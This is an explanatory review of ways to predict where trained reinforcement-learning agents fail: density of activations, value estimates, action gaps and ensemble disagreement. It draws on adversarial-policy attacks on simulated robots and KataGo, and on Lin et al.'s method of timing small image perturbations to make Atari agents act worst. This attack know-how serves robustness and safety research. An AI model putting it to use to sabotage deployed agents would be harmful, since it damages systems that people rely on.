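The experiment that began the study of density and failure in trained agents also introduced adversarial policies, which are opponents trained to beat one particular agent, like those that later defeated KataGo. Such an opponent can only act in the shared world, as any other player could, and cannot tamper with the agent's sensors.

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues attacked simulated robots in four two-player games. Other researchers had trained the robots by having them play against each other for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps. In You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. Kick and Defend is a penalty shootout. In Sumo Humans, a player wins by staying on its feet after the other has fallen, and Sumo Ants is the same game with four-legged robots.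 Each robot observes its own joints and the positions of its opponent's joints.

Gleave and colleagues froze the network of one robot, the victim, which turned the game into an ordinary reinforcement learning problem for its opponent. They trained the opponent for 20 million time steps, less than 3% of the number used to train the victim. The opponent received a positive reward for a win and a negative reward for a loss or draw. The attack used the victim's actions but never its weights or activations.

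In You Shall Not Pass, the trained adversary lay on the ground in contorted positions and never stood up, yet the runner fell over without being touched. The adversary won 86% of games, while a normal blocker won 47%. To test whether the runner fell because of what it observed, Gleave and colleagues replaced the opponent's position in the runner's input with a fixed, typical value. With this change, the runner beat the adversary in 99% of games but did worse against the normal blocker, whose share of wins rose from 47% to 78%.

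The same trick cannot work in Sumo Humans, where a player that falls over loses. There the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring, and one victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against the other two victims, the adversary won 62% and 45% of games, less often than ordinary opponents did. Adversaries performed poorly in Sumo Ants, where the victim observes 15 numbers describing the opponent's joints, compared with 24 in Sumo Humans. Gleave and colleagues suspect that a victim is easier to confuse when its opponent controls more of its input.

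They then recorded activations from two hidden layers of each victim. Each layer has 64 units, which gives 128 activations per time step, and they collected 20,000 time steps against each opponent. They fitted mixtures of 5 to 80 Gaussians to the activations from games against one normal opponent, using full and simplified covariance matrices. Twenty Gaussians with full matrices did best in most cases, both on held-out recordings and on a criterion that penalises complicated models.

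The agent's activations were least likely under the mixture in games against the adversary, and only slightly more likely against an opponent that moved at random. Against normal opponents not used to fit the mixture, they were almost as likely as in the held-out games, except in Sumo Humans, where they were as unlikely as against the random opponent.

Set beside the results of the games, these likelihoods are a poor guide to danger. In You Shall Not Pass the comparison is as follows:

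| Opponent | How likely the victim's activations were | Games the opponent won |
|---|---|---|
| Normal blocker | High | 47% |
| Random movements | Very low | Under 1% |
| Adversary | Lowest | 86% |

Random and motionless opponents also won under 1% of games in Sumo. They won 30% to 50% in Kick and Defend, but a goalkeeper there wins whenever the kicker misses, so those wins are weak evidence that unfamiliarity causes failure. Gleave and colleagues concluded that most victims cope well with strange observations unless someone has optimised those observations against them. Results in Sumo Humans support this, since ordinary opponents looked as unfamiliar as random ones but still won at ordinary rates.

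In this experiment, the agent's activations were equally unfamiliar when it failed and when it won easily. The experiment doesn't show that density would have led anyone to the weakness, because Gleave and colleagues measured density after building the attack and compared opponents rather than individual states. An engineer who had only the density model and a random opponent would have found low density but no failures.

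Low density could also be a result of the failure. A runner observes its own joints, so its activations are probably unusual after any fall, whatever the cause. Recordings of whole games include time steps from both before and after the fall, but a drop in density would count as a warning only if it came before the runner lost its balance.

Training the runner further against the adversary reduced the adversary's wins from 87% to about 10%. A new adversary then won at least as often as the first by lying down where the runner would trip over it. The runner can trip this way without seeing anything that confuses it, so there is less reason to expect its activations to show a sign of the fall beforehand.

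### Density models that mistake foreign data for normal data

So far the density model has at least assigned low density to strange opponents, as one would expect, but this is not guaranteed. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a normalizing flow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then tested it on photographs of house numbers. They reported likelihood in bits per dimension, where a lower figure means a more likely image. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.46 and house numbers 2.39. An image consists of 3,072 numbers, so the gap is about 3,300 bits, and a typical house number received a density around $2^{3300}$ times higher than a typical CIFAR-10 photograph. Two other types of generative model also assigned higher likelihood to the house numbers. A flow trained on house numbers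 did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 photographs.

Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, build on a formula that accounts for this. Let $P$ be the normal data, $Q$ the foreign data and $p_\theta$ the fitted model. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\log p_\theta] - \mathbb{E}_Q[\log p_\theta] = D(Q\,\|\,p_\theta) - D(P\,\|\,p_\theta) + H(Q) - H(P).$$

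The left-hand side should be positive, since normal data should be more likely than foreign data. $D$ measures how badly the model matches the data, and the entropy $H$ measures how varied the data are. If the foreign data are much less varied than the normal data, $H(Q) - H(P)$ is strongly negative and can outweigh the other terms.

Even a perfect density model can assign higher density, on average, to foreign data than to normal data. Suppose the normal data follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the foreign data cluster around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The average log density is then −1.42 for the normal data and −0.92 for the foreign data.

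Kim and Yoon added noise to the house-number images, which made them more varied, and above a small noise level the AUROC was close to 1. Because a real detector isn't told which images are foreign, they add noise to every image, and add more when its features are less like those of known images. A separate, pretrained network extracts the features. A variant that gives the flow only the noise, without the image, worked about as well. Detection evidently depends mostly on the resemblance between features, which supports measuring familiarity inside a network rather than on raw pixels.

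Activations may also be affected. Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that models of speech have the same flaw, so it is not limited to images. Kim and Yoon also point to earlier findings that reducing an image to a single constant colour can make the problem worse. A covered camera does roughly that to a robot's input, and the resulting activations could be unusually uniform and be mistaken for common ones.

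One proposed remedy uses the fact that, in high-dimensional spaces, almost no samples may lie where the density is highest. In a standard normal distribution with 128 dimensions, the density is highest at the centre, but the squared distance of samples from the centre averages 128, with a standard deviation of 16. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) therefore tests whether the likelihood of new data is close to the usual values for ordinary data, and flags likelihoods that are too high as well as too low. This test detected the foreign data in several of the cases from 2018. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) starts from the related observation that generative models concentrate probability around low-dimensional surfaces in the data space. Density can be very high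 on such a surface even though the region contains hardly any probability in total.

Neither idea helps with state E. The average score under a standard normal is 1.42, and the states' scores differ from it by 0.48 for A, 0.38 for B, 4.00 for C, 4.62 for D and 0.42 for E. E now ranks above B but below A, and the AUROC is still 4/6. A density model fails on images of house numbers because it misjudges how unfamiliar they are, but E has nothing unfamiliar to detect.

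### Benchmarks that insert anomalies

Since 2024, several groups have built benchmarks for out-of-distribution detection in reinforcement learning, the task of noticing when an agent's situation differs from those it was trained on. Most of the detectors tested use observations or state transitions rather than the agent's activations, but these benchmarks are still the closest thing to a systematic test of unfamiliarity as a warning signal.

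In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) compared eight detectors on one agent that lands a simulated spacecraft. They fitted each detector to 30 normal flights and tested it on 20 flights for each of nine anomalies, with the anomaly starting a third of the way through the flight. Two of the detectors scored density, one using the Mahalanobis distance and the other using kernel density estimation, which places a small bump of probability on every recorded state and adds up the bumps. To rule out the clock effect, they compared each anomalous time step with the same time step of an undisturbed flight. Even in flights without any anomaly, comparing late steps with early ones gave an AUROC of 0.66 for the Mahalanobis distance and 0.38 for kernel density, so this control was necessary.

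| Score | Mean AUROC | False alarms when the score catches 95% of anomalous steps |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting the next state | 0.874 | 38% |
| Statistics of recent time steps | 0.839 | 38% |
| Kernel density | 0.730 | 61% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 74% |

A score with these false-alarm rates might still help choose starting points for fuzz testing, but as a monitor it would keep interrupting a robot that was working properly.

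The averages hide large differences between kinds of fault. Kernel density scored 0.997 when the observations suddenly shifted to a different range. When the observations arrived late, each one was still normal, so a density score had nothing unusual to detect, and even the best detector scored only 0.697. Kernel density was the best of the eight detectors, at 0.919, when an engine control intermittently stuck, but Mittag and colleagues warn against concluding that it recognised the fault. It responded because the fault put the spacecraft into unusual states, and its alarm came on average 45 steps after the fault.

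These figures measure how well a score recognises anomalies, not how well it recognises failures. Mittag and colleagues edited five of the nine anomalies into finished recordings, including the shift that kernel density detected almost perfectly. The runs were already over, so these anomalies could not have made the agent crash.

In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) designed anomalies that are hard to see in any single step. They trained agents under random noise at three strengths, which reduced the agent's reward by about 1%, 25% or 50%. At a random moment in each test episode, the noise became correlated over time but kept the same strength, for example $Y_t = \phi\, Y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$, where $Y_t$ is the noise at step $t$ and $\varepsilon_t$ is a fresh random number. Similarly, a smudge on a camera lens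 causes the same error again and again.

The best earlier detector, PEDM, checks each step against a learned prediction of the next state. Its average AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.59 in the three groups of tests. Nasvytis and colleagues' own detector, DEXTER, computes statistics over the last ten observations and measures how easily random splits of the data isolate the result from the training examples, which is similar to measuring density. It beat PEDM in nearly all of these tests, scoring up to 0.99. On severe and sudden changes to a pole-balancing task, however, PEDM scored 0.90 to 1.00 and DEXTER only 0.55 to 0.71. Whether a situation looks familiar depends on whether one examines a state, a transition or a stretch of time, since any of these can be new to the agent while the others look normal.

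*Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction between an agent reaching a state it rarely met in training and the world responding differently than before in a familiar state. Its detector consists of five networks that learn to reconstruct the next state given the current one, and it raises an alarm if all five reconstruct it badly. The researchers ran 2,000 episodes in each of four simulated tasks, with half in the original environment, a quarter with random disturbances of the actions and a quarter with altered physics, such as different gravity. The overall AUROC was 0.759 to 0.875, higher than that of four earlier detectors in every task. However, the averages for those earlier detectors cover only the tests they were meant for.

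Prashant and colleagues set their alarm threshold from errors in normal runs, so it can control how often a normal transition raises an alarm. They also describe it as guaranteeing a chosen detection rate, but it cannot, because errors in normal runs put no lower limit on the error for a foreign transition. In their test for unfamiliar states, the states to detect were rarely visited ones with unpredictable outcomes, such as those with high velocity. Because rarity was part of the label, a detector of rarity should do well, and its score does not show whether the agent fails in those states.

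The benchmark study *Can you trust your Agent?* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2024) compared several detectors and found it difficult in practice to distinguish harmless unfamiliar events from potentially unsafe ones, which is the difference between C and D in the five-state table. It also found that standard evaluations can be misleading, because a detector's rating depends on how the evaluator defines "unknown".

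## Do the agent's own value estimates show where it will fail?

Latent density measures only how familiar a state is. A value estimate predicts the reward that will follow from a state, so if failures reduce that reward, states that often lead to failure should have low values. But the estimate comes from the same agent that makes the mistakes. If the agent has learned something false about a state, it may overrate both the state and the wrong action.

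### Signals available from a single agent

Below, $\hat V$ and $\hat Q$ stand for the agent's estimates, which may differ from the true values.

| Signal | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Low value | $-\hat V(s)$ | The agent's estimate of the failure rate, mixed with anything else that lowers reward |
| Prediction error | $\delta_t = r_t + \gamma \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t)$ | An unexpected change, for better or worse |
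| Return spread | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (\theta_i - \bar\theta)^2$ | Randomness that the agent expects in the outcome |
| Value swing | Largest $\lvert \hat V(s_{i+1}) - \hat V(s_i)\rvert$ over the last $k$ steps | An undecided outcome or an unstable estimate |
| Action gap | $\max_a \hat Q(s,a) - \min_a \hat Q(s,a)$ | The stakes: how much a wrong action would cost |

Low value is the simplest of these, and an engineer can also average value over a cluster of similar internal states. Value ranks states by estimated failure rate only if failure alone affects the return. When Rupprecht and colleagues generated Atari frames with low values, some showed an agent about to lose the game and others showed a screen with no points left to score. Values also tend to fall towards the end of an episode because less reward remains, so a low-value alarm may partly reflect how close the episode is to ending.

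The prediction error compares two estimates of the same return, one made at step $t$ and one made a step later, after the agent has received the reward $r_t$. Suppose the agent expects a return of 10, then receives a reward of 1 and lands in a state it values at 5. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the error is $1 + 4.5 - 10 = -4.5$. Random events cause such errors even if the estimates are perfect. If the agent overrates every state on the way to a crash by the same amount, the error stays close to zero until the crash because the estimates agree with each other.

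The return spread requires an agent that predicts a distribution of returns, usually as a list of quantiles $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_N$. It measures randomness in the environment, such as gusts of wind, whereas the spread of several value networks is meant to show where the agent lacks knowledge. A wide return spread doesn't necessarily mean a high failure rate. If a failure lowers the return by 100 and happens with probability $f$, the variance is $100^2 f(1-f)$, which is the same for a state that fails 10% of the time and one that fails 90% of the time. The average of the worst predicted returns avoids this problem.

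The action gap measures the stakes, but a related gap $g$, between the estimated values of the best and second-best actions, also affects how easily a small change flips the agent's choice. Suppose that no action's estimated value changes by more than $L$ per unit of distance between states. The agent then chooses the same action everywhere within a distance of $g/(2L)$ of that state. A large $g$ therefore makes the choice hard to flip but means that a flip loses a lot of value, while a small $g$ may allow an easy flip that loses little. An engineer has to decide whether to look for easy flips or harmful ones before choosing whether to flag small or large gaps.

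### Scoring the five states

The first of the three networks in the five-state table can serve as the single agent. Its value for each state is its estimate for going right, the action it rates highest.

| State | Value | Action gap | True failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, common and easy | 9 | 4 | 1% |
| B, common and beside a drop | 8 | 18 | 3% |
| C, rare and harmless | 7 | 1 | 1% |
| D, rare and dangerous | 5 | 1 | 60% |
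| E, familiar-looking blind spot | 9 | 4 | 90% |

D has a lower value than all three safe states, which gives 3 points. E ties with A, which adds half a point, and has a higher value than B and C, which adds nothing. The AUROC for low value is therefore 3.5/6, or about 0.58.

If a large action gap is the alarm, D ties with C and E ties with A, for half a point each, and E's gap is larger than C's, for one more point. The AUROC is 2/6, or 0.33, which is worse than guessing. Reversing the signal after seeing this result would raise the score to 4/6, which is a good reason to fix the direction of an alarm in advance.

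The gap does single out B, where going left loses 18 points. This helps show where a sensor fault or an attacker would do the most damage. But the agent goes right in B, and only 3% of its runs fail.

No comparison between the agent's own action values can reveal that its preferred action is wrong. The condition for a wrong action was $V^*(s) - Q^*(s,\pi(s)) > \delta$. If we replace the unknown true values with the agent's estimates, the left-hand side becomes

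$$\max_a \hat Q(s,a) - \hat Q(s,\pi(s)) = 0$$

in every state, because the agent chooses the action with the highest estimate. In E, the agent either prefers the wrong action or has no good one, and its estimate of 9 is the same as in the easy state A.

### KataGo's estimates in games it was losing

KataGo is an unusually clear test of whether a low value estimate warns of failure, because its value estimate is a probability of winning. One output of its network estimates this probability, and another suggests moves. Before each move, the program searches a tree of possible continuations and evaluates them with the network. The number of visits per move measures how much it searches, and at 4,096 visits KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

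Wang and colleagues trained an opponent against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving on to stronger ones with more search. The opponent could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. Training their first successful opponent took only 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It exploited the scoring rules for computer Go, under which a player gets no points for territory that still contains enemy stones. KataGo, playing without search, passed while the opponent's stones were still in its territory, and the opponent then passed too, which ended the game.

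KataGo lost 247 out of 250 of these games. After its last move before the end of each game, it estimated its chance of winning at over 99.5%, but it won only 1.2% of them. On average, it expected to win by about 135 points when it was one move away from losing by 86. The opponent's network estimated the opponent's chance of winning at 98.6%, close to the actual 98.8%, so a network of this kind can learn to judge these positions.

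Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early and trained another opponent, which discovered the cyclic exploit. The opponent places a small group of stones that looks dead, and KataGo surrounds the group with a chain that forms a closed loop. The opponent then slowly encircles the loop and captures all of it. A human player could easily save the loop in time.

| KataGo's settings | Games | Won by the opponent |
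|---|---|---|
| With the passing rule, no search | 1,048 | 100% |
| With the passing rule, 4,096 visits | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Without the passing rule, 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Without the passing rule, 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

For most of a typical game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 99%. The estimate collapsed late, often one move before the capture. In one game that a Go expert on the team analysed, the estimate passed 90% before move 10, which was reasonable because the opponent had played poor opening moves. KataGo could have saved its loop of stones until move 189. A high estimate was therefore justified for a good player in KataGo's position, but not for KataGo, which would fail to save the loop in time.

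KataGo's value estimate also collapsed too late to help. In 25 lost games where KataGo searched 1,600 visits per move, Wang and colleagues found that its last chance to win came an average of 6.4 moves before the fastest possible capture. In 25 games at 10 million visits, the average was 8.4 moves. An alarm triggered by the fall in value, one move before the capture, would miss the last chance to win in most of these games.

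Looking back at finished games, Wang and colleagues found one quantity that was high much earlier. They calculated KataGo's prediction loss,

$$-\big[\,y \log \hat V + (1-y)\log(1-\hat V)\,\big],$$

where $y$ is 1 if KataGo wins and 0 if it loses. An estimate of 99% gives a loss of 0.01 in a game that KataGo wins and 4.6 in a game that it loses. In the opponent's wins, the average loss stayed above the level of KataGo's games against itself for most of the game, and came close to that level only 40 to 50 moves from the end. But the formula contains the result $y$. During play nobody knows the result, and an estimate of 99% looks the same whether KataGo is about to win or lose.

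The step-to-step prediction error can be computed before the game's result is known. Go gives no reward until the game ends, so without discounting, the error is the change in the estimated chance of winning. The error stays near zero while that estimate stays near 99% and becomes large only when the estimate collapses, so it gives no earlier warning than the estimate itself.

Swings in the value estimate look slightly more promising as a warning sign. In some games KataGo's estimate jumped up and down before settling on a loss, while the opponent's estimate changed slowly and was less confident. In one randomly chosen game, the jumps occurred between moves 248 and 272, during a fight in which both sides repeatedly recaptured the same point. Such fights can also make the outcome uncertain in ordinary games. To tell whether swings are a useful warning, we would need to know how often they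 occur in games that KataGo wins and whether they begin before the last chance to save the loop. Wang and colleagues report neither.

KataGo's training probably explains the false confidence. Its network learned to predict the results of games between copies of itself, and KataGo's creator, David Wu, notes that loop-shaped groups are normally very rare. When one appears, a copy with the same blind spot may not try to capture it. The estimates can therefore be accurate on average in training games but badly wrong against an opponent that aims for loops. Because these positions are rare, a density score might have flagged them, but Wang and colleagues did not measure density.

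### A trace of the weakness inside the network

After finding the exploit, Wang and colleagues searched KataGo's activations for its cause. They compared pairs of nearly identical positions, only one of which contained a complete loop. In one pair, they changed the colour of a single stone, which affected neither the best next moves nor which player was ahead. Many versions of KataGo still evaluated the two positions very differently.

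Up to layer 25, the activations for the two boards were fairly similar. In layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels (grids with one activation for each point of the board) differed across the entire board. These differences were absent in a control pair in which both loops were already broken. When KataGo's developers trained it on cyclic positions, the same channels changed. Wang and colleagues don't claim that the channels cause the misjudgement, since other measurements showed differences beginning around layer 21.

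An engineer without the exploit would have had little chance of finding this. The network has about 40 layers like this one, with about 10,000 channels in total, and the engineer would have needed to know that loops matter to make the comparison that exposed the important ones.

An engineer without such knowledge could compare KataGo's evaluations after a quick search and a long one, and flag positions where they differ. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo had its last chance to win but chose a losing move after 1,600 visits. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. However, in five positions from games it lost at a million visits, KataGo still chose a losing move after a billion. Even 10 million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

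### Value errors in the defended agents

Tseng and colleagues give an example of how large such a value error can be. Their transformer-based Go agent evaluated an 11×11 position in which black is winning but the stones form a loop. After 512 visits, the agent gave white an average winning chance of 79.9%. This estimate fell to 1.7% when they swapped one stone to break the loop, and to 6.5% when they kept the original position but used 2,048 visits.

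Both checks work on this position. The estimate is very sensitive to a minor change, and a longer search corrects it. But Tseng and colleagues constructed the position by hand because they already knew about the weakness. In real games, even with 65,536 visits per move, the agent lost 78% of the time to an opponent trained against it. Its vulnerability to the original opponent appeared early in training and grew as the agent became stronger, so its judgement of loops did not improve with its general play.

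More search did not fully protect the retrained versions of KataGo either. According to *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this work by the research organisation FAR.AI, a new cyclic opponent still beat the December 2023 version in 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536.

Tseng and colleagues also found a "gift attack", which doesn't involve loops. KataGo gives up two stones and needs to capture one back, but the rules forbid the recapture because it would repeat an earlier board position. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network has an input that marks such moves as illegal. The attack won 91% of games at 512 visits but became much less effective above about 1,000. A Go expert on the team suspects that it works only if KataGo rates the gift highly enough to play it and doesn't search far enough to see the consequences. If so, comparing short and long searches should detect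 the gift attack more reliably than the cyclic one, though nobody appears to have tested this.

### Does the action gap mark costly moments?

Attackers were among the first to use the action gap. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, wanted to disrupt an agent while altering as few of its observations as possible. They attacked only when the agent strongly preferred one action to another:

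$$c(s) = \max_a \pi(a|s) - \min_a \pi(a|s) \ge \beta.$$

For agents that estimate $Q$, the attack first converted the estimates into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes each probability proportional to $e^{\hat Q(s,a)}$. It then altered the image slightly so that the agent's least-preferred action looked best. In Pong, altering the image just as the ball approached the paddle made the agent miss, but altering it when the ball was far away had no effect. Across five Atari games, attacking about 25% of time steps reduced the agents' reward as much as attacking every step.

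This is good evidence that the gap marks moments when interference does a lot of damage. The evidence would be stronger with a comparison against attacks on a randomly chosen 25% of steps, since those might also do nearly as much damage as attacking every step. The experiment also forces the agent to take its worst action, so it cannot show where the agent fails when nobody interferes.

The conversion to probabilities also loses information. In the five-state table, $c$ is 0.46 for C and D, 0.96 for A and E, and almost exactly 1 for B. With a threshold of 0.9, an attacker would treat A and B alike, although a wrong action reduces the return by 4 in A and by 18 in B.

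Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, tested the gap against a measured quantity. They define the true criticality of time step $t$ as the reward an agent loses, on average, if random actions replace its own for $n$ steps:

$$c(t,n) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi'(t,n)}[R],$$

where $R$ is the return from step $t$ onwards and $\pi'(t,n)$ is the policy with the random actions. To measure it, they return a game to step $t$, insert random actions, let the agent finish, and repeat this many times. This is too slow for use during operation, so they estimate the result from the action gap. For one type of agent, A3C, they use the difference between the largest and smallest log probabilities of its actions, and for another, APE-X, the difference between the largest and smallest $Q$.

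The researchers used 1,000 measured time steps per agent to work out how much reward a given gap puts at risk. The safety margin is the largest number of random actions for which the loss stays below a chosen tolerance with 95% confidence. On 200 time steps kept for testing, the limits on the loss held in 93% to 100% of cases. The method gives fairly reliable limits even though the gap is a noisy guide to criticality. In the shooting game Beamrider, many states with large gaps had a true criticality near zero. In Pong, the network underestimated the importance of some situations, although the agent almost always scored close to the maximum.

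Grushin and colleagues then asked whether the gap was large just before the agent died in Beamrider. For A3C, 47% of deaths followed a time step whose gap was among the largest 5%, compared with 22% for APE-X and 5% expected by chance. They conclude that supervising 5% of decisions could prevent almost half of the A3C agent's losses.

That conclusion depends on how much warning the signal gives. These are the average safety margins at the looser of their two tolerances, in numbers of random actions:

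| Agent | One step before death | Four steps before death | Average over the episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| A3C | 2.48 | 3.42 | 9.20 |
| APE-X | 2.00 | 4.50 | 4.72 |

Four steps before death, the APE-X agent's margin was almost the same as at any other time. The A3C agent's margin was already low, but if each step covers four video frames, as is usual for Atari agents, four steps last only about a quarter of a second. That is too short for a human supervisor to react, and the agent may already have had no way to survive. The figures also don't count false alarms. In an episode of 2,000 steps, the top 5% would be 100 steps, and at most a few of those would directly precede a death.

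A deeper problem, which Grushin and colleagues acknowledge, is that when the agent's own action causes its death, random actions are no worse, so the true criticality is low. By their definition, a large gap at that moment is a false positive. They explain that the gap is still useful because the agent has learned from similar situations, where it usually acts well, that one action is much better than the others, and it still rates that action far above the others when it is fatal. If that is right, the gap predicts some failures because agents tend to die in dangerous places, and it would not pick out a blind spot that looks like an easy state.

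### Why newer criticality measures disagree

Huang et al. and Lin et al. treat a strong preference for one action as a sign that a state is critical. Some recent work takes the opposite view. *CARL* (2025), a method for training agents on multi-step tasks, treats states as critical when the agent is undecided between several actions, and reports that critical states have clearly higher action entropy than others. *DiVeR* (2026) samples several actions from a robot's policy and measures how widely they scatter in the policy's internal representation. The sampled actions cluster tightly while the arm moves through free space and scatter more just before it grasps an object. The amount of scatter correlated with a measure of criticality obtained by running the robot onwards from each state.

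The two views concern different mistakes. *Drowning in Routine* (2026) defines a state as routine if the return has the same distribution whichever action the agent takes, counting only actions it has some chance of taking. An agent that always goes right in B has just one such action, so B is routine by this definition, even though going left would be a disaster. Lin and colleagues' formula includes the action the agent would never choose, so it ranks B first. Their measure suits a team worried about interference, while a measure of indecision suits one worried about the agent's own choices. However, measuring indecision misses mistakes the agent makes without hesitation, such as KataGo's.

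*Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) gives an example of high stakes without failure. It examines 206 states of a simulated taxi linked to the formally verified property that the agent completes two jobs with certainty. With a threshold of 100 for the gap between the highest and lowest $Q$, 22 of these states count as critical. If the property holds in all of them, an alarm based on this gap would flag these 22 states even though the agent always completes both jobs from there.

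The gap relies on actions that would never happen. One remedy is to consider only small disturbances, as *Where Small Mistakes Matter* (2026) does with a method called SCRIM. SCRIM trains an adversary to add a limited disturbance to a robot's actions and a network to estimate the resulting returns, then uses both to score every state in a set of demonstrations. This comes closer to the definition of a brittle region as one where a small disturbance can cause a large loss, but it isn't an attack-free signal because it requires training an attacker.

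### Searching for states by their value

The signals so far rank states that already exist in a log or a game record, whereas the image generator of Rupprecht and colleagues supplies new ones. To find states in which even the best action has a low value, they minimised a smooth version of the maximum,

$$T^-(q) = \frac{\sum_i q_i\, e^{\beta q_i}}{\sum_k e^{\beta q_k}},$$

where $q_i$ is the agent's estimate for action $i$. The larger $\beta$ is, the closer this comes to the highest $q_i$. Subtracting a smooth minimum gives a smooth version of the action gap, and maximising it produces high-stakes states. In the diving game Name This Game, these showed the diver close to the pipe that refills his air, and in Kung Fu Master they showed enemies closing in from both sides.

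The strictly attack-free alternative to this search is to sort recorded frames by the same formulas and look at those with the highest and lowest values. Rupprecht and colleagues concede that they could have found that the agent neglects its oxygen in Seaquest from the 10,000 recorded frames, but with more effort.

Generating images can produce new situations, which sorting cannot. In the driving simulator, 73% of the generated images differed noticeably from the nearest recorded image in more than a fifth of their pixels. But a new image is useful only if the agent responds to it as it would to the real situation. Rupprecht and colleagues tested this by letting agents play from reconstructed frames. In Pong the score stayed at 14, but in Q*bert it fell from 64 to 31, so the generator must have lost details that the agent needed. The agent's value estimates for generated Q*bert images are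 therefore less reliable.

The low-value driving images may have lacked endangered pedestrians because the generator could not draw a person about to be hit, whatever the agent's value estimates were. It had learned from an environment where pedestrians crossed carefully. The absence of such images therefore could not have established the flaw on its own.

A more direct test is to list known dangers, place each one in a simulated scene, and check that the agent's value estimate falls. This needs no opponent or generator. It can expose a blind spot like E because the engineer compares the estimate with an independent judgement of the danger rather than with the agent's other estimates. However, the test covers only dangers that someone thought to list, and before the attack on KataGo, the list probably wouldn't have included a loop of connected stones.

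## Does disagreement among several trained networks predict failure?

We can't tell that an agent has learned something false by comparing its value estimates only with other numbers from the same network. Training several networks separately for the same job provides an outside comparison. If their answers differ, at least some of them are wrong, but agreement doesn't prove them right because they may all share the same error.

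### Why separately trained networks diverge

Training starts from random weights and adjusts them to fit data that arrive in random order. Many different settings of the weights fit the same data about equally well. Where data are plentiful, these settings must give similar outputs to fit the data. Elsewhere the data don't constrain the outputs, which depend on a network's starting weights and on chance during training.

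In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with a choice between two slot machines. Their data contain only plays of the first machine, which pays out half the time. They trained a group of networks, called an ensemble, to predict what each machine pays. The networks' predictions agreed closely for the first machine, but their spread was about ten times as large for the second.

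The networks need to start training from different random weights. *Deep Ensembles* (2019) found that networks trained this way learn quite different functions. Networks taken from a single training run make similar predictions, even when their weights have moved far apart, so copies of one agent saved during training are a poor substitute for several separately trained agents. *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) also reports that different starting weights and data orders reliably lead networks to different solutions.

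Networks that have learned different solutions can still give the same wrong output. They usually share a design, training method and data source, and any of these can lead them all to the same answer in a state none of them has seen.

### Formulas for the spread

The members can be policies, value functions or models that predict the next state. For $K$ policies, Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020), in *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, add up how far each policy's action probabilities diverge from the average:

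$$D_\pi(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \sum_a \pi_i(a|s)\, \log\frac{\pi_i(a|s)}{\bar\pi(a|s)}, \qquad \bar\pi(a|s) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\pi_i(a|s).$$

The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Suppose one agent goes left with a probability of 90% and another goes right with a probability of 90%. The average is 50% for each direction, and $D_\pi$ is about 0.74. If both agents choose each direction with a probability of 50%, the average is the same but $D_\pi$ is 0, so the formula doesn't measure how undecided a single agent is.

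Policies can also differ harmlessly, for example if one robot passes an obstacle on the left and another on the right. Value functions trained for one and the same policy avoid this problem. Rotman and colleagues, who applied both signals to an agent for streaming video, sum the distances $|V_i(s) - \bar V(s)|$ from the average value. Zhang, Abbeel and Pinto (2020), in *Automatic Curriculum Learning through Value Disagreement*, use the standard deviation instead:

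$$\sigma_Q(s,a) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\big(Q_i(s,a) - \bar Q(s,a)\big)^2}.$$

Here the bar denotes an average over networks, not over actions. For models that predict the next state, with $\mu_i(s,a)$ as the prediction of member $i$, the corresponding spread is

$$U(s,a) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\big\lVert \mu_i(s,a) - \bar\mu(s,a)\big\rVert^2}.$$

This formula compares only the average outcome that each member predicts. If all members have learned that wind pushes a robot around unpredictably, their averages can still match, so the wind's randomness does not count as disagreement. A more cautious alternative is the largest difference between any two members, which *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies to predicted rewards. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*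 (2021) compared several measures with the true prediction error for a simulated hopping robot, and the ensemble's variance followed that error most closely.

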